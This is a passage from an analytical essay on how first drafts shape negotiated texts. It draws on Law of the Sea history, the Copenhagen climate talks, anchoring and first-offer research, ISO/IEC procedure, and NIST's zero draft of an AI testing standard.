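Within a year the conference had partly given it that protection. The United States and others complained that Engo had altered a compromise on seabed mining after the negotiations ended. In April 1978 the conference decided that neither the president nor a committee chair could revise the text on his own initiative. A change had to come out of the negotiations or be presented to the full conference and win widespread and substantial support there as improving the chances of consensus. Before this decision, a chair could rewrite an article on his own judgement, much as the chairs who drafted the EU's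 code of practice could between rounds. The new rule reduced the chairs' power but made what they had already written harder to remove.

The table follows four provisions on the deep seabed from the first text to the final convention.

| Provision | 1975 text | Along the way | 1982 convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the deep seabed | Common heritage of mankind | Unchanged | Common heritage of mankind |
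| Seat of the seabed authority | Jamaica | Kept in 1977, with a note that Malta and Fiji had also offered | Jamaica |
| Who may mine | The authority itself, or others if it chose to involve them | The authority's own company on some sites, states and private companies on others | The arrangement reached along the way |
| Council seats reserved for large investors and mineral consumers or importers | Six of 36 | Nine in Pinto's unofficial draft | Eight of 36 |

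The survival of the common-heritage clause is almost no evidence of the 1975 drafters' power, because the UN General Assembly had already adopted the principle in 1970, after three years of talks. *The International Seabed and the Single Negotiating Text* (Lowe, 1976) describes those talks in detail. Measuring a first draft's influence by how many of its words were copied would still count the clause as a success for the draft.

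The choice of Jamaica is more telling. Engo included it because the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, had backed it in Caracas. Two years later the conference had still not discussed where to put the authority, and the chairs kept Jamaica in the text even though two other countries had offered to host. Delegates finally chose Jamaica over the other candidates in 1981. Jamaica might have won on the bloc's support alone, but its rivals had to displace a country already named in the draft.

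The most important seabed article did not survive. Engo's text had the authority conduct mining directly and involve states or companies only "if it considers it appropriate". Earlier in the Geneva session, Pinto had suggested a parallel system, with some sites for the authority and others for states, but he took it out of his draft after the Group of 77 rejected it. The idea returned in the 1976 revision, over the objections of developing countries, and the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1977)139* (1977) describes the committee as deadlocked later that year. The parallel system eventually went into the convention. Leaving it out of the first draft had not eliminated it, because the countries that wanted it had the technology for seabed mining and could license their own companies if the talks failed.

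Landlocked states had much weaker alternatives to an agreement. They wanted rights to fish and minerals in the 200-mile zones of coastal countries. On the morning the conference asked for single texts, Amerasinghe reported that no real agreement on these rights seemed near. Miles argues that coastal states had effectively captured the Group of 77, and that the 1976 text therefore failed to meet the interests of landlocked and other geographically disadvantaged states. The convention gives landlocked states a claim to part of the surplus fish in nearby zones, but no share of the oil or gas there. They could refuse to sign, but coastal countries were already claiming wide zones, and a failed conference would not have stopped them.

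Industrial and landlocked states both disliked the draft, but only the industrial states obtained a major rewrite. This fits the setter model, in which a drafter has less power over members with a good fallback. But the chairs may not deserve much of the blame for the landlocked states' defeat, because a majority dominated by coastal states could have reached a similar result from another draft.

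In April 1982 delegations could still propose formal amendments, but every one put to a vote failed. The conference then adopted the whole convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, and countries that joined had to accept nearly all of it. The United States voted against it, largely because of the rules on seabed mining, and Britain and West Germany abstained.

The chairs had produced a text that could pass the conference, but most industrial countries, which had the ships and money to mine, would not join until the seabed rules were rewritten again. A 1994 agreement removed the limits on production and the duty to transfer technology, and required the authority's mining company to begin through joint ventures without guaranteed funding. It also let groups of states with particular interests block council decisions.

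### A chair's draft that failed

Denmark hosted the 2009 UN climate conference in Copenhagen and, as host, supplied its president. On 8 December, the second day, *The Guardian* published a leaked draft agreement that Danish officials had shown to a small group of countries. Developing countries objected that it would weaken the distinction between their duties and those of rich countries, and that Denmark had prepared it without them. The UN's climate chief called it an informal paper for consultation, and Denmark never formally presented it.

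The Danish text's one-sidedness does not fully explain its failure at Copenhagen, since delegates negotiated from Engo's seabed text even though it was one-sided too. The Law of the Sea conference had asked its chairs for drafts, and everyone received them together, whereas nobody had asked for the Danish text. Countries that disliked the Danish text could also insist on using drafts from two working groups that had been negotiating openly for years. In Geneva, the alternative to the chairs' drafts was to return to the list of 243 provisions.

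The Copenhagen conference ended with an accord negotiated by some 25 political leaders, which the full conference "took note of". According to Third World Resurgence, negotiators soon argued about which text to start from in the 2010 talks. Developed countries led by the United States wanted a working-group chair to write a new draft based on both the accord and the group's existing text. Many developing countries objected because the accord had no legal status in the UN process. Experienced negotiators evidently thought the starting text was worth fighting over, though they may have overestimated its importance.

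At the next conference, in Cancún in December 2010, the Mexican hosts consulted widely and presented a compromise near the end, which the conference adopted over Bolivia's objection. The compromise kept much of the Copenhagen accord's substance, including the goal of limiting warming to 2°C and a promise of climate finance. The more open procedure probably helped similar content pass, but governments also had another year to think and badly wanted to avoid a second public failure.

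### Copied treaty text

Computers can compare the full wording of many treaties and measure how much one took from another, while case studies can follow only a few clauses. In *Who Wrote the Rules for the Trans-Pacific Partnership?* (2016), Todd Allee and Andrew Lugg compared the text of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 Pacific countries, with 74 earlier trade agreements that its members had signed since 1995. The United States was a party to all ten of the agreements that matched most closely, and the match was even closer in some controversial chapters, such as the one on investment.

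Reuse on this scale is common. In *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), Allee and Manfred Elsig found at least a hundred trade agreements that took 80% or more of their content from a single earlier treaty. The first draft in a trade negotiation is therefore often largely copied from an older agreement.

Copying shows where words came from, but not what would have happened without them. Six of the other 11 Pacific members already had trade agreements with the United States, so accepting its usual wording may have required little change from them. They may also have accepted American wording in return for concessions elsewhere, or because lawyers and courts already knew how to read it. Extensive copying can also hide an important change. A treaty could reproduce 95% of a draft and differ only in one exception that removes most of the draft's effect. In an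 AI test, raising the threshold from 10 points to 30 would alter a single number but could change the result.

The United States, the main drafter of the Pacific agreement, withdrew in January 2017. The remaining 11 countries kept most of the text but suspended 22 provisions, about half of them on intellectual property. Those provisions are a better measure of American influence than the copied wording, because the other members set them aside as soon as they no longer had to satisfy the United States. The measure is still incomplete, because the 11 countries wanted a quick agreement and hoped the United States might return, so they had reasons to keep other American wording whether or not they liked it.

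### Brackets, rival texts and new drafters

Diplomats have several ways to keep a first draft from settling too many questions. The most common is to put disputed wording in square brackets, often with alternatives side by side, so that readers don't take it as agreed. Writers of a testing standard could do the same with a threshold or a list of risks.

Brackets also direct attention away from everything outside them. IALA's *Record of Decisions* (2020) comes from a conference in Kuala Lumpur on a treaty to create an international organisation for lighthouses, buoys and other aids to navigation. A committee worked from a March 2019 draft and, on the conference's instructions, reviewed the items in brackets. It also considered written changes to the basic text submitted by Japan, Peru, Iran and several other countries. The text outside the brackets was therefore still open to change, but countries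 had to draft the changes themselves. A drafter who places the brackets can influence which questions the meeting takes up first.

Rival texts protect dissenters better because each side can propose a complete alternative, but they can also be slow. In 1968 a UN committee on the seabed could not agree on a set of principles, so it reported two, one backed mainly by developing countries and the other by developed ones. As Lowe recounts, an informal drafting group helped produce a synthesis the following year, but countries still disagreed on even the main features of the future rules. The General Assembly adopted its declaration only at the end of 1970. Some of this delay reflected real conflict that a single text might only have hidden. The 243 provisions in Geneva are stronger evidence that the format itself wasted time, because the same committee had a usable single text within weeks of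 abandoning that format.

Changing the drafter between rounds prevents one person from interpreting every comment. The Council of the European Union, where member governments negotiate laws, does this through a presidency that passes to a different country every six months. Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic each wrote compromise versions of the EU's AI Act. Each new team needs time to learn the material. Rotation also spreads control over the revisions but not over the original structure, which the European Commission chose when it wrote the proposal that all three countries revised.

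A first draft's categories and structure can last for years. Fred Iklé, a former head of the US arms control agency, wrote in *International Negotiation* that those used in both major US–Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms in the 1970s went back to the Johnson administration, which left office in January 1969. Bracketing individual numbers as disputed would not have reopened the categories. Proposing a rival outline at the start might have, and an outline takes far less work to write than a rival treaty.

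A committee short of time could also limit rival drafts to the clauses its members disagree about most. In Geneva, delegates would have received both Pinto's and Engo's versions of the seabed articles, but only Galindo Pohl's text for most of the rest. The landlocked states would still have needed a second version of the articles on fishing and minerals, which they could have obtained only if someone outside the coastal majority had helped decide which clauses counted as disputed.

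## Anchoring experiments and what they show about drafts

Anchoring, the influence of a first figure on later judgements, could sway a committee member who has no settled view of how strict a test should be. Psychologists have measured it since the 1970s, mostly by asking individuals to guess quantities or pairs to negotiate a price.

### Guesses, house prices and prison sentences

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45% in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

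Researchers often express such results as an anchoring index, which divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors. An index of 0% means people ignored the anchor, and 100% means their estimates moved as far as the anchor did. Here the estimates differed by 20 points and the anchors by 55, so the index is 36%.

People also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. A rough calculation that a committee starts early and never finishes could have a similar effect.

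Anchoring also affects experts. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale took estate agents and business students around a house in Tucson, Arizona, and gave them information packets that differed only in the asking price. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, while those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The anchoring index was 41% for the agents and 48% for the students. Only about one agent in ten named the asking price among their main considerations. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports a later experiment in which the agents' index was 67%.

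Agents had a reason to give the asking price some weight because it carries some information, but a dice roll carries none. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a 9 proposed about eight months on average, and those who rolled a 3 proposed about five. Experience in the relevant field of law did not reduce anchoring.

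Anchoring can be much weaker in real markets. Across more than 14,000 home sales, overpricing an average house by 10 to 20% raised its selling price by only $117 to $163. Buyers can compare a house with others nearby and walk away from a bad deal. A committee writing the first threshold in a new field has little to compare it with, so its members are more like the people in the wheel experiment than like home buyers.

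### Two explanations, both in trouble

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor, move away from it, and stop too soon. On this account, called insufficient adjustment, people stop at the first value that seems plausible. A delegate who considers any threshold between 10 and 30 points reasonable for the biology test will settle on 30 if the draft threshold is 40, and on 10 if it is 5.

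The other main explanation, selective accessibility, is that considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it. To judge whether a house could be worth $750,000, a buyer thinks of its large garden and modern bathrooms, and those features influence the buyer's estimate. Similarly, a delegate who reads a draft threshold of 30 points might think of the problems false alarms cause, while one who reads 10 might think of what one additional successful attacker could do.

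If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too soon, giving them less time should leave their estimates closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this prediction in four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm it. In two studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two options to allow faster answers, anchoring disappeared. They would discard the current version of the model, although they expect some other theory of adjustment to prove the most useful.

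Selective accessibility also has problems. In 2019 Adam Harris and colleagues reported that they had repeatedly failed to replicate one of its key results. Psychologists can therefore predict which way a number will shift people's estimates more confidently than they can explain why, which makes it harder to design a remedy. If haste caused anchoring, for example, a committee could weaken it by allowing more time for comments. The studies by Röseler and colleagues give little support to that idea, though they varied the time allowed for a quick judgement, rather than for a comment period lasting months.

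### First offers in negotiations

Unlike a random number, a first offer comes from someone with an interest in the result. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It reports most results as *g*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, a unit for how widely individual results spread. If used-car sale prices have a standard deviation of $1,000, a *g* of 0.42 means that sellers who made the first offer got $420 more on average than sellers who waited.

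The reported correlation between first offers and final deals was 0.62. Correlation, *r*, measures how closely two quantities move together and runs from −1 to 1. Squaring 0.62 gives 0.38, so differences in first offers account statistically for about 38% of the variation in final deals. First offers may not have caused all of that variation, because a seller with a better car will both ask for more and get more. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the opening offer.

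| Comparison | Average effect | Corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Deal for those who moved first rather than second | *g* = 0.42 | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Size of first offer and value of final deal | *r* = 0.62 (*g* = 1.56) | *g* = 0.82 to 1.44 |
| Deal after an ambitious rather than a moderate first offer | *g* = 1.14 | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Chance of any deal after an ambitious first offer | *g* = −0.42 | No bias detected |
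| Recipient's feelings after an ambitious first offer | *g* = −0.40 | About −0.34 |

Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. Petrowsky and colleagues applied seven methods for detecting or correcting this bias, and the last column gives the range of corrected figures they produced. For moving first, three of the four corrected figures were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that ambitious offers lead to better deals is stronger, although the estimated effect also shrinks after correction. A drafter who goes first but proposes something moderate may therefore gain little or nothing.

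The size of the advantage also depends on how far apart the researchers set the offers. When one opening offer is 10% higher than another, the predicted *g* is about 0.45, so the average of 1.14 partly reflects the large gaps that experimenters chose. Results varied widely between studies, and Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that the true effect of moving first could easily be slightly negative in one setting and very large in another.

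Ambitious offers also led to more failed negotiations and left their recipients less satisfied with the deal, the process or the other party. The finding on failed negotiations comes from only seven studies, all of single-issue negotiations. But these effects could matter a good deal for a voluntary standard, because a company that resents the draft can stay in the talks and then decline to adopt the final version.

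### More issues, smaller effects

First offers mattered less in negotiations with more than one issue, and a standard settles many issues at once. Across all three measures of the final deal, the average effect was 1.17 with one issue, 0.35 with two and 0.71 with three or more. The effect was smallest with two issues, but only five studies had exactly two. No negotiation in the analysis had more than eight issues, whereas a testing standard can have dozens of clauses.

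When a negotiation covers several issues, the recipient of an offer can give way on one and ask for something in return on another. An opening offer can also reveal too much. Suppose a company's draft includes public reporting of test results, which a safety agency also wants. The agency can pretend to dislike the clause and demand a stricter threshold in exchange for accepting it. Petrowsky and colleagues had expected such problems to turn the first mover's advantage into a disadvantage in complex negotiations. That has happened in some experiments, but not on average.

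The researchers then ran two experiments of their own, registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In one, 1,052 Americans played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant, negotiated only over its price, and could pay at most $25 million. The seller's opening demand was randomly set at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. In the other, 1,069 people negotiated over several issues in the sale of a café, again with four levels of opening demand. Buyers could make up to four counteroffers, and the scripted seller refused any below the opening demand.

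In both experiments, each step up in the opening demand raised the final counteroffer, by 0.50 standard deviations in the plant sale and 0.38 in the café sale. Each step also made buyers more pessimistic about reaching a deal and gave them a worse view of the relationship, and these effects were not significantly smaller for the café. If the same holds for standards, an extreme draft with many clauses would shift the other parties' positions less than an equally extreme draft with few, but would do nearly as much harm to relationships and to confidence in reaching agreement. However, the two sales differed in more than the number of issues, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of complexity.

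The buyers also reported what they had been thinking, and their answers fit neither explanation of anchoring. Those who faced higher demands said they thought less about the purchase's good points and felt freer to move away from the seller's figure. Buyers may not know how they reached a number, but Petrowsky and colleagues point out that poor self-knowledge should produce no pattern rather than a reversed one. Anger best predicted whether buyers expected the talks to fail. In the plant sale, how powerful the seller seemed best predicted the buyers' final counteroffer.

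The result about power complicates any claim that a draft works by anchoring. A committee that reads a lenient threshold in a large developer's draft may give way because it concludes that the company will not adopt anything stricter. Its members would then be responding to possibly correct information about the company's position, and they might have given way just as far if the company had stated that position without naming a figure.

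A drafter in a weak position may even lose by going first. Maaravi and Heller (2021), in *Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All*, asked 171 Israelis for their opening offers in a version of the plant sale. When both sides had poor alternatives to a deal, buyers' opening offers averaged 21.80 million shekels and sellers' averaged 21.74 million. A buyer who waited would have heard about the same price and could then have bargained it down. Nobody in the experiment negotiated, so the loss is an inference. But a public agency that has no access to models and fears that companies will walk away could make the same mistake by drafting a laxer test than the companies would have proposed.

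### From numbers to wording

A standard consists mostly of wording, and the closest experiments on wording come from contract law. Korobkin (1998), in *Inertia and Preference in Contract Negotiation*, asked law students to advise NextDay, an invented delivery company, on a contract with a catalogue business. NextDay wanted a clause that limited its liability for late packages to foreseeable losses. Some students learned that the law already limited liability this way unless the contract said otherwise, and stated the minimum NextDay should accept to give up that protection. Others learned that the law imposed full liability, and stated the maximum NextDay should pay to limit it.

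The clause was worth the same to NextDay in both cases, and Korobkin supplied the alternative wording, so changing the contract took no drafting. Yet students valued the clause at $6.96 per package when NextDay already had it and at $4.46 when NextDay had to bargain for it. Korobkin repeated the experiment with a clause that excused NextDay from delivering when events made delivery impracticable, and then varied the background.

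| Clause, and where the starting position came from | Value if NextDay already had it | Value if NextDay had to bargain for it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability, from the law | $6.96 per package | $4.46 per package |
| Limited liability, from a form contract that departed from the law | $7.24 per package | $4.08 per package |
| Excuse, from the law | $188,000 | $56,000 |
| Excuse, from a law that had just reversed the old rule | $139,000 | $31,000 |
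| Excuse, from the law, though most contracts departed from it | $63,000 | $20,000 |

Students consistently preferred whatever would apply if nobody did anything. They favoured the new rule over the long-established one, and favoured the legal default even when most of the industry contracted out of it. An economist might expect lawyers to favour a legal default because courts have interpreted it and everyone knows how it works, but that doesn't explain these choices.

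The form-contract experiment most resembles a committee working from a draft. Students learned that both companies had agreed to start from a trade association's standard contract, whose terms were the opposite of the law's. The students then took the form rather than the law as their starting position, and valued its terms accordingly. A draft standard could replace existing practice as the starting position in the same way. Once a committee adopts the draft as its working text, a company may have to justify its usual testing method.

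Korobkin attributes the preference to fear of regret. He cites an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about two investors who each ended up $1,200 worse off, one because he had switched shares and the other because he had decided not to. Ninety-two percent of participants thought the one who had switched would feel more regret. A committee member may likewise expect to feel worse if a dangerous model passes a biology test that the member chose to replace the draft than if it passes a flawed draft that the member left alone.

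In a further experiment, Korobkin found that the preference vanished when students knew for certain the outcome of each choice. The results in the table fit this pattern. Students who had an accountants' estimate of the cost of full liability valued the clause about 1.6 times as highly when they already had it. For the excuse, where they had no estimate, the ratio was more than three. Few such estimates exist in AI testing, so inertia should be strong there, though trial runs of rival tests might weaken it.

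These students gave advice individually and never negotiated, so the experiments show that their preferences changed, but not how much of that change would survive in a signed contract. People also commonly demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Sunstein (2002), in *Switching the Default Rule*, found this among law students, who valued holiday time more when the default rule granted it to them. Korobkin expects one party's preliminary draft to have the same power as a form contract, but his experiment used a form from an association to which both companies belonged. A rival's draft might arouse suspicion instead, as the Danish text did in Copenhagen.

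### Arguing against the anchor

If an anchor works by bringing supporting reasons to mind, thinking of opposing reasons should weaken it. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested this in 2000 by taking a ten-year-old car to 60 German mechanics and dealers. They suggested it was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 marks and asked for an expert opinion. The two suggestions produced valuations about 1,000 marks apart. When the researchers also asked for reasons against the suggested price, the gap fell to about 350 marks.

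A similar remedy has worked in negotiations. Adam Galinsky and Mussweiler found in 2001 that the first mover's advantage disappeared when the other party concentrated on their own target or on how poor the first mover's alternatives were. Warnings seem to do less. In 2022 Röseler and other colleagues tried to replicate earlier work and found that warning people about anchoring did not change its strength. A chair who tells members not to be swayed by the draft's figures will probably achieve little.

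The remedy of listing reasons came from the selective accessibility theory, so the failed replications of that theory make it less clear why the remedy should work. It could still work in some other way. For example, the mechanics may have taken the question as permission to disagree with a customer.

Public comment on a draft already invites objections, so it may provide some of this remedy. But the wording of the request could matter. Asking for missing practices encourages readers to add to the text, while asking for the best reason a threshold is too high and the best reason it is too low makes every commenter argue against the figure. Listing such reasons also takes knowledge. The mechanics could easily name worn parts, but a delegate who has never seen a laboratory trial with novices may not be able to name anything wrong with a 30-point threshold.

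A committee could avoid the problem by asking members to write down their own figures before they see the draft. It could also leave the number blank, as mediators sometimes do in a single negotiating text. A blank removes both the anchor and the default, so members have to choose a figure themselves.

### Where a standard resembles the experiments

Numerical thresholds are the part of a draft standard that most resembles the anchoring experiments. Members have to judge a quantity, few have a firm view of what it should be, and the draft may contain the first figure they see. This applies to the uplift that triggers further safeguards and to the amount of computing power above which a model falls under the rules. It applies equally to less prominent numbers, such as how many novices a trial needs or how many days a company has to report a failure.

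A drafter can choose how precise to make such a figure. Precise offers anchor amateurs more strongly than round ones, so €121.63 has more effect than €125, which has more effect than €120. Too much precision can weaken the effect on experts. A threshold of 23.4 points might impress a delegate from a trade ministry but lead a statistician to question why it is so precise.

Definitions and test methods are more like Korobkin's clauses, because the drafted wording stands unless someone changes it. However, his students had the alternative wording in front of them, while a committee member has to write an alternative. If a drafted method survived, a researcher therefore could not tell how much was due to inertia and how much to the effort of writing a replacement.

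A list of risks that a committee debates for months resembles these experiments much less. It is not a number, and committee members often have instructions from an employer or a government. An agriculture ministry will notice that a draft omits crop diseases, no matter how the draft frames the subject. Members can also consult colleagues, gather evidence and form alliances between meetings, whereas 357 of the 374 effects in the 2025 meta-analysis came from one-off encounters.

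Months of argument might weaken an anchor, or repeated work on the same text might strengthen it, as the American advisers at the Law of the Sea conference expected. A standards body could test this for one threshold with little effort. With its members' consent, it could send half of them a draft with a threshold of 10 points and the other half a draft with a threshold of 30, then ask each member for a preferred figure before the first meeting and again, privately, after the last.

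## First drafts in standards committees and the NIST zero drafts

Standards committees have written rules about who may propose a draft and how others can change it. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the main international committee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Each member country has one vote. INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, decides what the United States proposes and how it votes.

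### From proposal to published standard

The *ISO/IEC Directives*, the rule book of both organisations, set out six stages for developing a standard. The Directives give extra weight to participating members, which are countries that have agreed to vote and contribute to the committee's work.

| Stage | What happens to the text | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| New project | A country or other authorised body proposes a standard, normally with a draft or outline | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, and four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) promising experts |
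| Working draft | A working group of experts writes and revises | Agreement within the group, with no national ballot |
| Committee draft | Countries on the committee send comments | Consensus or, in case of doubt, two-thirds of participating members that vote |
| Enquiry draft | All national members can vote and comment | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
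| Final draft | Countries vote yes or no | The same two thresholds |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | No further vote |

Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes cast against an enquiry draft without technical reasons. If 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote on an enquiry draft, it needs yes votes from at least 20 of the 30 participating members, and it fails if 11 or more of the 40 vote against it.

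Under these rules, sustained opposition from a major interest on an important point prevents consensus, and the committee's leaders judge whether an objection qualifies. A country that keeps objecting can therefore lose, but it can also delay a text for a long time if the leaders consider its objection serious.

The proposer has its best opportunity to shape a standard at the start. Under the Directives, a country proposing a standard should make every effort to supply a working draft, or at least an outline, and must nominate a project leader. If the draft is mature, the committee can skip some of the early stages. In the first ballot, countries vote only on whether the committee should take on the project, so a country that likes the subject but dislikes the draft has a reason to vote yes and try to change the text later.

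The project leader, whom SC 42 and its sister committees usually call the project editor, keeps the master copy and puts the group's decisions into words. The editor must act for the whole committee rather than for one country, and the group can overrule any choice of wording. But the editor usually comes to the meeting with a suggested reply to every comment, so the group discusses those replies first. An editor who stays from the first draft to the last is in much the same position as the setter in Ali and colleagues' model.

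Countries submit comments on a form with columns for the objection, the proposed change, and the committee's decision to accept the change, accept it in another form, note it or reject it. A commenter who leaves the proposed change blank leaves someone else to write it, and a busy group can easily just note the comment. NIST has used a stricter form for its own documents. The form Microsoft (2019) used to comment on NIST's plan for federal work on AI standards required "specific replacement text".

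Changes become harder to make as the text advances. At the enquiry stage, a country cannot vote yes on condition that the committee fixes a clause. It has to vote no, give technical reasons, and say which changes would turn its vote to yes. At the final stage, the committee no longer amends the text and defers technical objections to the next revision. The committee therefore begins under something like an open rule and ends under a closed one. The exception is an enquiry draft that passes and needs no technical changes, which skips the final ballot and goes straight to publication.

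### Firms that arrive late

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli report a survey of American and European firms about their part in international standards. They found that firms needed to get involved early to have much influence, because a draft's main technical choices are hard to undo once it circulates widely. European firms generally heard about new proposals sooner than American firms and had more success in shaping them.

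Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how each side organises its standards work at home. A typical European country has one national standards body, which passes news from ISO to firms and takes a single position back to ISO. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, only loosely coordinated by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO. American firms had enough expertise and money, but many learned of a proposal too late.

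The surveys measured managers' beliefs about their own influence, which may differ from their actual influence. European countries also hold many more votes than the United States, so their firms might do better even if all firms got information at the same time. A firm can also have early access without drafting anything. The surveys are good evidence that early access matters, but weaker evidence about the effect of drafting.

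### A finished text from one company

Office Open XML, the file format behind Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents, reached ISO and IEC as a complete text written by one party. Microsoft took the format to Ecma International, an industry standards association, in late 2005. Ecma's committee aimed for full compatibility with Microsoft's existing formats, so a redesign was never on the agenda. Ecma approved a text of about 6,000 pages in December 2006 and sent it to ISO and IEC on the fast track, which takes an existing standard directly to a ballot like the one at the enquiry stage.

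The text failed its first vote, in September 2007. Among participating members, 53% of votes were in favour, well short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of all votes were against, just over the limit. Countries sent some 3,500 comments, which Ecma reduced to 1,027 distinct points and answered. In February 2008, national delegations met in Geneva for five days to resolve the comments. They discussed a minority of Ecma's answers individually and voted on the rest in writing. Countries then had a month to reconsider their votes, and the text passed with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against.

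Opponents had advantages that critics of an AI testing standard would probably lack. They included IBM, which could pay people to read 6,000 pages, and they had a rival format, OpenDocument, which ISO and IEC had already published as a standard in 2006. Even so, they won changes only within Microsoft's design. The most important change split the standard into a "strict" version and a "transitional" one that kept features from older Office files. Microsoft's own products continued to save files in the transitional version by default, which limited the effect of the split.

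Microsoft had other sources of power besides drafting. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered partner companies marketing support if they joined the national committee and voted yes. The Swedish standards institute later annulled its vote, officially because one company had voted twice. Most of the world's offices also already used Microsoft's software and would have kept using its formats if the standard had failed, so a country could reasonably prefer an imperfect public description of those formats to none. But the schedule favoured the existing text, because five days was enough time to correct details but far too little to write an alternative.

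### A constant nobody replaced

Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted it, and it entered an ISO/IEC standard in 2005 and a NIST one in 2006. The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and the standards printed both points. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them. Anyone with that number could work out the generator's internal state from about 32 bytes of output and predict all later output.

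Replacing the points would have taken little work, and an appendix to the NIST standard explained how users could generate their own, but in practice a product had to use the printed points to get US government certification. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, later disclosed that in 2004, well before the standard was published, he had asked where one of the points came from. He was told that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating it in a way others could check, and that the person answering could not discuss this in public.

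NIST kept the method after the 2007 warning. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported, based on leaked documents, that the NSA had written the standard and eventually become its sole editor. NIST then advised against using the method and removed it from the revised standard in 2015. An advisory committee told NIST in 2014 that it could take the NSA's advice but needed enough in-house expertise to assess it and, if necessary, reject it.

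No one outside the NSA has proved that the agency kept the secret number, and few committees have a member suspected of sabotage. The text lasted for a more ordinary reason: the NIST standard also contained three faster generators, so cryptographers who distrusted this one could avoid it instead of fighting to remove it. The company RSA nevertheless made it the default in a widely used software library. Critics found the flaw within about a year of the standard's publication, but the text changed only when a scandal made keeping it embarrassing.

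### NIST writes the first text

NIST launched a pilot project in March 2025 to supply standards committees with first drafts. These "zero drafts" are detailed proposals that NIST develops with public input and then submits to a standards body before a committee begins work. Stakeholders had told NIST that AI standards were needed quickly and that they required many kinds of experts who rarely take part in standards work. These aims conflict because a larger group usually takes longer to agree. NIST plans to gather views from a wide group first and give the committee a text that already reflects them.

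NIST offered four topics and, after hearing from stakeholders, chose two: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It set aside a standard on marking or tracing AI-generated content and another on terms for the parts of AI systems. Stakeholders could suggest other topics, but most were choosing from the list NIST had written. NIST says it may return to the topics it left out if the pilot continues.

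For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. The result goes to INCITS/AI, an American committee in which technology companies are well represented. INCITS/AI has to agree to propose the document to SC 42 before other countries can vote on it in SC 42's new-project ballot. Slides by Jesse Dunietz of NIST, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, show the text reaching the standards body "at an advanced stage".

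NIST's zero drafts give the United States a single early text that many American organisations have already discussed, which is much of what Büthe and Mattli found it lacked. Other countries may see the drafts the same way. A delegate from Japan or Germany can email comments to NIST like anyone else, but NIST decides what to do with them.

### What the testing outline settles

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification*, released in July 2025, is a 17-page outline that follows the usual structure of an ISO/IEC standard. Its most fully developed clause defines terms. The table applies the draft's four main terms to a model that might help novices make a pathogen.

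| Term | Meaning in the outline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Judging whether, or how far, something meets set criteria, by a documented method | The whole assessment of whether the model is dangerous |
| Testing | Measuring specific characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure | A fixed set of biology questions |
| Verification | Checking that a system meets the specifications it was built to | Whether the model refuses every type of request its specification says it should |
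| Validation | Checking that a system meets the requirements of a particular intended use | Whether the model suits a hospital laboratory |

In NIST's draft, evaluation is the broad category. Testing is one way to evaluate, and verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. NIST took its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, the vocabulary for quality management, and based its definition of testing on the ISO 17000 family. SC 42's members are familiar with these definitions, which should help the wording survive revision.

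These definitions could still greatly affect frontier models. An expert who probes a model freely for dangerous behaviour is probably evaluating it but not testing it, because the procedure is neither fixed nor repeatable. If a contract later required "testing" in this sense, a company could comply without any open-ended red-teaming. Validation is even harder to apply because it requires knowing the use and the user, and a developer about to release a general-purpose model to millions of people knows neither in any detail.

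The outline is also a framework and does not prescribe methods. Each organisation sets its own objectives, turns them into requirements, and chooses suitable ways to check them. NIST lists misuse and security among the typical concerns, and wants organisations to consult interested parties and give assessors enough support and independence. But the outline would not require a biology test, set a minimum number of novices or state how much uplift is too much. Of the seven parts of an evaluation standard, it would fix the definitions and some of the reporting, and leave the list of risks, the method and the threshold mostly to whoever applies it.

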